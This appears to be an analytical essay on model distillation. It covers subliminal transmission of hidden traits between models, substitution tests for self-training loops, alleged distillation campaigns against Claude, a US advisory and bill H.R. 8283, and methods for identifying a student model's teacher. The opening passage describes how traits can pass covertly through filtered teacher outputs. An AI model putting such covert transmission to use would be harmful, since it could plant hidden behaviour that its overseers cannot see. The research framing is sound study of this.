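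In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute subliminal learning to training only an adapter instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect depended on the adapter's size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also usually weakened or vanished when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer in a small model with all its parameters trained, so adapters can't be the whole explanation, but the effect is fragile.

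Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a new skill could pass in the same way. They taught a Qwen model an arbitrary function from four integers to four others, which took 50,000 examples. This teacher then produced 260,000 pieces of text, and the researchers removed any that contained digits or words from the task's prompt. A student trained on the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position explained 38% of the variation in the function's outputs. The teacher explained 92%, and the best linear formula explained 27%. A student trained on the sampled tokens alone explained none of the variation. Training on sampled tokens did strengthen a skill the student already had, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

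The risk of passing on hidden traits is therefore greatest when a developer distils one of its own models into another with the same base and trains on the first model's token probabilities. Text sampled from a rival's unrelated model transmits hidden traits much more weakly, though the student can still learn whatever the text openly contains.

### Classifying a pipeline by its parts

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classifies self-improving systems by who makes each change (the system, a teacher or both) and separately by where the feedback comes from. The parts of a training loop need separate labels too, because a single label can't describe a student that writes its own answers to problems that a larger model wrote. The table classifies six pipelines by the source of each part.

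| Pipeline | Candidates | Scores | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | student | teacher's token probabilities | existing prompts |
| Agentic-R1, second stage | student, with additions by teachers | answer key | existing problems |
| SPARQ | student | larger model's answers | larger model |
| Yue and Vance, with Sonnet as judge | student | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | existing questions |
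| ReST-EM | the model itself | answer key or program tests | existing problems |
| AlphaGo Zero | its own search | rules of Go | self-play |

The table leaves out pretraining and warm starts. Agentic-R1's student, for example, had already learned from R1 how to reason before Du and colleagues began. Of the six, only AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters, so it is the only one whose starting model can't have learned from another model.

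### The substitution test

A developer can test how much a loop depends on a stronger model by replacing the part the stronger model supplies with the trained model's own version, keeping everything else the same, and measuring how much performance drops. Two of the experiments above include this comparison. Random rewards are a more extreme version of the test because they replace the part with one that carries no information.

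| Experiment | Original part | Replacement | Gain with the original | Gain with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | problems and answers from a 27B model | the 9B model's own | 9.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Yue and Vance | Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | the student's own majority vote | 5.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Shao and colleagues | rewards for correct answers | random rewards | 29.1 points | 21.4 points |

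Yue and Vance's figures are averages over two students and three sets of questions. They conclude that a grader needs no knowledge of its own, because the vote came within 0.2 points of the answer key. Compared with Sonnet, however, the vote lost about two fifths of the gain. Some of that loss may come from how it was measured, since Sonnet also helped decide which test answers counted as correct.

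A small drop in performance without the stronger model is good evidence that the loop doesn't need it on that task, with that student and amount of training. A large drop is harder to interpret, because the stronger model may have supplied something other than knowledge. With an OLMo model as judge, Yue and Vance's Llama student began answering one set of questions in full sentences, and it correctly answered a third of those it used to get wrong. A judge that only rewarded longer answers might have had the same effect.

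Average scores can also miss important differences. Yue and Vance's strict judges caused about as many refusals overall as equally strict random rejections did, but concentrated them in particular categories. Anyone running the test needs to compare results by category, and use pass@k with a large k if they claim the stronger part caused expansion.

The test measures only what the stronger model adds during the loop. If the student started as a distilled copy of its judge, replacing the judge with the student's own verdicts may reduce its performance only slightly, because the student already has much of the judge's knowledge.

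Replacing one part at a time can also hide a dependence. Suppose a warm start and a judge can each give the student the same 20-point improvement. The score then stays the same if only one of them is replaced, but drops by 20 points if both are. To rule this out for all five parts, a developer would have to train 32 versions of the model, one for each combination, and repeat each several times to separate real losses from chance.

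## Telling from outside which method was used

A substitution test requires retraining the student, so only the developer can run one in full. Outsiders must rely on indirect evidence, such as query logs from a stronger model's owner, the developer's published documents, or the finished model's writing.

### Claude as a grader for DeepSeek

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their models with Claude's output (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

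| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What the queries targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading against rubrics, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, tool use, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |

Anthropic calls all of this distillation, including DeepSeek's use of Claude to grade answers against rubrics. By Anthropic's account, that use made Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning. In that kind of training, the student writes the candidate answers and the teacher only scores them, so it is self-training with scores from another model. DeepSeek also used Claude for ordinary distillation. It gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them, which produces text for a student to copy.

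Anthropic gives only a total for DeepSeek's queries, so the number used for grading is unknown. If all 150,000 exchanges had been grades, they would have covered less than 3% of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training, though that would be enough for a small experiment.

Anthropic could also see only its own side of the exchange. A developer can use a grade to reward an attempt, filter answers before fine-tuning, train a cheaper judge or measure a model's quality, and the query may look the same in each case. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert says he thinks DeepSeek was experimenting with rubrics. He considers it "extremely unlikely" that Claude's grades fed a live reinforcement learning run, because the access was spread too widely.

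The evidence about who sent the queries is stronger. Anthropic says request metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also observed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to that model within 24 hours, which is hard to explain unless MiniMax wanted the new model's abilities.

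Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures, because it competes with all three laboratories and supports restrictions on chip exports to China. In the same post, it argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so doesn't show that the restrictions have failed. We can't tell from the number of queries how much they contributed to that progress.

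### How much the queries could matter

Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion, so he thinks the two companies collected enough to improve their models meaningfully.

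The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's set. But long exchanges are plausible because most of the queries came from MiniMax and concerned coding agents, which read and write a lot of text.

Volume is also a crude measure, as Lambert says. Hu and colleagues' student improved greatly with only 920 answers from R1, so 150,000 exchanges could greatly help a model that lacked a skill. DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model, so it probably had less to gain. Lambert adds that training on a teacher's text sometimes makes a student worse, and that large-scale reinforcement learning requires the student to generate its own attempts, which no number of Claude's answers can replace.

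Lambert concludes that distillation isn't a crucial factor in these labs' post-training, although he finds Anthropic's concern fair. He relies on synthetic data to build open models, so tighter rules would affect him too.

### The agencies' advisory

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI reached a much stronger conclusion in September 2026. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…*, names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three laboratories that Anthropic accused. It describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

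The agencies infer this from the sophistication of the campaigns and their scale, which they put at billions of tokens since late 2024. A few billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the roughly ten trillion that a model such as GPT-4 is pretrained on. It could still be a large share of the data for fine-tuning, which uses far less. The advisory doesn't estimate what share of any company's training data came from American models, so readers can't check the word "core".

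The dates in the section on DeepSeek don't fit together. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 came out later that year, in the following order:

| Model on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 |
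| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

None of these eight could have contributed to the original R1, and the last three came out after the period the advisory gives. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek updated during 2025, but that wouldn't explain the three models that came out after the period ended. Of the models listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available before R1. The list also omits o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from before R1, even though OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning.

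The skills on the agencies' list also match R1 poorly. They include legal work, writing, question answering and agent functions, but not mathematics, and the advisory mentions reasoning only in general terms. R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics came during reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and the advisory contains no other explanation for it.

The dates fit the claim about Moonshot better. The agencies say the company trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on June 9, 2026. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported the same accusation on July 22. The six weeks between those dates are enough time to fine-tune a model on another model's answers, though hardly enough to pretrain one.

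The word "distillation" can also mislead in the case of Kimi K3. Xie and colleagues list it among the models built with on-policy distillation from several teachers. That method requires the teacher's token probabilities, which Lambert says commercial models don't expose to customers, so the teachers were presumably models that Moonshot could run itself. A mention of distillation in Moonshot's technical reports would therefore not confirm the agencies' claim.

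The US government has its own interests here, including its chip restrictions and the lead of American companies. Klaassen (2026) points out in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that eight days before the advisory, the Justice Department argued in OpenAI's copyright case that training on copyrighted text is fair use. That argument is compatible with the advisory if the government objects to fraudulent access, but much harder to reconcile with it if the government objects to learning from someone else's text.

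A supporter of sanctions conceded in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written before the advisory, that the public record didn't show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The advisory has since named models and skills, but it doesn't measure what they contributed.

### Accounts from China

DeepSeek's account and the American accusation don't quite contradict each other. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base's pretraining data contained OpenAI answers but say that DeepSeek did not add them deliberately. The agencies allege that DeepSeek deliberately collected training data for V3 and R1. DeepSeek has an obvious reason to credit its own methods, and outsiders can't check its account either, because it has published its models' parameters but not the text it trained them on.

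Chinese officials have defended distillation more than they have denied it. A November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by NDTV, describes a July meeting in Chengdu where American officials raised the subject. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no commitments. This account comes from an American official, and China's internet regulator didn't respond to Reuters.

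Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and building 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate multilingual training text for smaller Qwen models.

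These documents are better evidence of training than a provider's logs, because the people who did the training describe it. They show that Chinese developers and universities distil American models, sometimes openly. They are weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because the examples involve small datasets and because companies have little reason to publish anything that could get them into trouble.

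The government documents encourage distillation for industrial use but, according to NDTV, don't instruct companies to distil American models. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three estimated how much distillation had contributed.

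American companies distil one another's models too. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that AI companies generally do this. Sokhansanj suggests that DeepSeek's distillation may not have gone much beyond normal practice, because DeepSeek made far fewer queries than Moonshot or MiniMax but has some of China's most powerful models. These query counts include only the queries to Claude that Anthropic found.

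### How H.R. 8283 draws the line

The bill on distillation that has gone furthest in Congress is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

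- get around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs or interactions to build or improve another model

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern and timing, their focus on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. Training that the owner permits doesn't count as an attack.

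The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 43 to 0 on April 22 to send an amended version to the full House (*Foreign Affairs Markup Summary*, 2026). In June the sponsor, Representative Huizenga, offered the text again as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). This version makes the Commerce Department responsible for identifying attackers, instead of the State Department, and leaves the definition unchanged.

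The bill has not become law. A similar U.S. Senate bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, went to the Banking Committee in August. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* listed three chip bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the final defence package, and H.R. 8283 was not among them.

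If the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act passed, the government would publish a list of foreign attackers and could impose sanctions on them. The Congressional Budget Office, in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), expects the extra reporting and information sharing to require the equivalent of five full-time employees.

### Borrowed judges and purchased answers

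The laboratories' terms of use contain restrictions similar to the bill's third condition. According to NDTV's summary, OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. The table applies the bill and such terms to five cases. No court has interpreted the bill, so the readings of it follow its wording.

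| Case | H.R. 8283 | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company trains on a closed American model's answers, against the terms | attack | breach |
| The same company only has the model grade its student's answers | probably an attack | probably a breach |
| The same company buys a finished set of answers from someone else | unclear, since the buyer makes no queries | the buyer may never have agreed to them |
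| An American company trains on a rival's answers | no sanctions, because they apply to foreign entities | breach |
| A laboratory trains a small model on its own large model's answers | not an attack | not a breach |

A borrowed judge falls under both rules because its grades are outputs that the developer uses to improve a model. Sokhansanj likewise counts judges and verifiers as part of what people now call distillation. The objection that grading doesn't extract the judge's capabilities would probably fail, because the bill also covers "interactions" and applies to improving a model as well as replicating one. There is some evidence for the objection, since a grader's knowledge barely improved students' answers to new questions in Yue and Vance's experiments.

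The bill doesn't cover a developer who trains a student on purchased answers, because its conditions all concern querying and the buyer doesn't query anything. The student still copies the teacher's text exactly as in ordinary distillation. The seller might count as an attacker if it broke the provider's terms when it collected the answers. The bill also covers foreign providers of fraudulent accounts, but a seller of text doesn't necessarily give anyone access to an account. Tiwari, a law student who has reviewed the existing doctrines, describes the same gap in contract law, where a provider's terms bind the customer who accepts them but not someone who obtains the outputs second-hand.

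Neither rule distinguishes distillation from self-training. Both depend on whether the owner gave permission, so they treat a pass-or-fail grade like a complete worked solution. They also treat the same solution differently depending on who asked for it. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. H.R. 8283 wouldn't apply to that model because the bill covers only closed models.

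In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the bill but considers its definition too broad. Under the third condition, breaching a company's terms of service could lead to federal sanctions even if the customer used an honest account, although these terms are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. Maldonado would require both intentional account fraud and systematic extraction. The definition would then still cover using another company's model as a judge through false accounts, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek did, but would exclude doing so openly in breach of the terms. It would remain unclear whether the definition covers someone who buys answers.

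Maldonado also objects that the public list would probably rely on what AI companies disclose, without independent verification, and wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name. Anthropic's report, for example, gives totals and conclusions but not the underlying logs.

Tiwari makes the opposite criticism, that both bills are too narrow because they ignore distillation between American companies. Lawmakers haven't agreed on a definition either. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, another House bill, from October, would have the federal standards institute NIST work one out with industry.

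### Finding a teacher in a model's writing

Researchers have also tried to identify a teacher from the student alone. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that simple similarity between the two models' answers was unreliable and that grammatical patterns worked better. The method replaces each word with its part of speech, so "the answer is wrong" becomes article, noun, verb, adjective. It then trains a classifier to recognise each candidate teacher's patterns. The classifier's accuracy was well above the 20% expected from guessing, but the paper reports considerable room for improvement.

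Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, added a comparison with an earlier version of the student. Their method, DistillDetect, gives each candidate teacher T a score:

score(T) = average over T's answers of [log π_student − log π_reference]

Both terms are averages per token, and the reference is the earlier version. Suppose the student's average log-probability is −0.9 on teacher A's answers and −0.7 on teacher B's, while the earlier version's was −1.2 on A's and −0.75 on B's. The student has gained 0.30 on A's answers and only 0.05 on B's, so A is the likelier teacher. The student's score is higher on B's answers because they were already easy for the earlier version to predict.

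Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students from three known teachers and kept the 19 that improved. DistillDetect picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Using the student's raw log-probabilities without the reference identified the right teacher for 29% of one teacher's students and for none of the other students. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which has an interest in detecting distillation, but the group tested the method mainly on open-weight models.

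Those results apply to a simple case, in which the student has one teacher and its training ends with fine-tuning on that teacher's answers. The method also requires the student's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student. When Rawat and colleagues applied it to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek-R1. If that match is correct, one Chinese model learned from another, a case H.R. 8283 doesn't address.

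### After further training

Most released models go through further training after distillation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested whether the teacher's habits survive it. Their method, SCOUT, needs only text:

1. The student and every candidate teacher answer the same prompts.
2. SCOUT converts the words to parts of speech, counts sequences of three to five, and averages the counts into a profile for each candidate. It drops the patterns that vary least between candidates.
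3. It measures the distance from the student's answers to each profile, then compares it with the distances from the other candidates' answers.

The result for candidate T is

Z(T) = (student's average distance from T − other candidates' average distance from T) / spread of the other candidates' distances

and the candidate with the lowest Z is the likeliest teacher. Suppose the student is 0.40 from both A and B, while the other candidates average 0.42 from A and 0.60 from B. With a spread of 0.05 in each case, Z is −0.4 for A and −4 for B. Most models write somewhat like A, so only the student's closeness to B is unusual. If the two lowest scores are close together, SCOUT gives no verdict.

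Jang and colleagues tested two small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and twelve public models that other groups had made from those two. Ten of the twelve had gone through reinforcement learning or self-play with no further text from R1. The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1, on two sets of mathematics prompts and two sets of conversation prompts.

| Method | Mathematics | Conversation |
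|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| DistillDetect, with the model before distillation as reference | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| DistillDetect, with the distilled model as reference | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
| Grammar classifier from 2025 | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |

DistillDetect failed when its reference model had already been distilled, because the comparison then measures only what changed afterwards. An outsider may not know which version to use as the reference, or may not have access to it. SCOUT avoids this problem but needs many prompts. On a single prompt, it picked R1 only 71% to 85% of the time.

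The test is encouraging but narrow. Every student had the same teacher and came from one of two small parent models. Only two of the models tested, the parents' starting models, had not been distilled from R1. SCOUT classified both correctly, but two models are too few to estimate its false-positive rate. Jang and colleagues also warn that candidate teachers can be too similar to tell apart if they are successive versions of one model or if one was distilled from another. If SCOUT identifies no teacher, the student may still have had one.

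A match doesn't show whether the teacher's text reached the student through direct queries, a purchased dataset or web pages such as those in V3-Base's pretraining data. It also doesn't show how much ability the student gained along with the style. The ten models trained further with reinforcement learning or self-play still wrote like R1, although some of their skill came from their own attempts.

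Using another model only as a judge is even harder to detect. These methods look for writing habits that a student picks up by copying a teacher's text, but a student that Claude only graded would have written all of its own training text. It might drift towards a style that Claude rewards, though none of these experiments tested for that. If Claude's grades improved a DeepSeek model, the clearest evidence would be in DeepSeek's training records.
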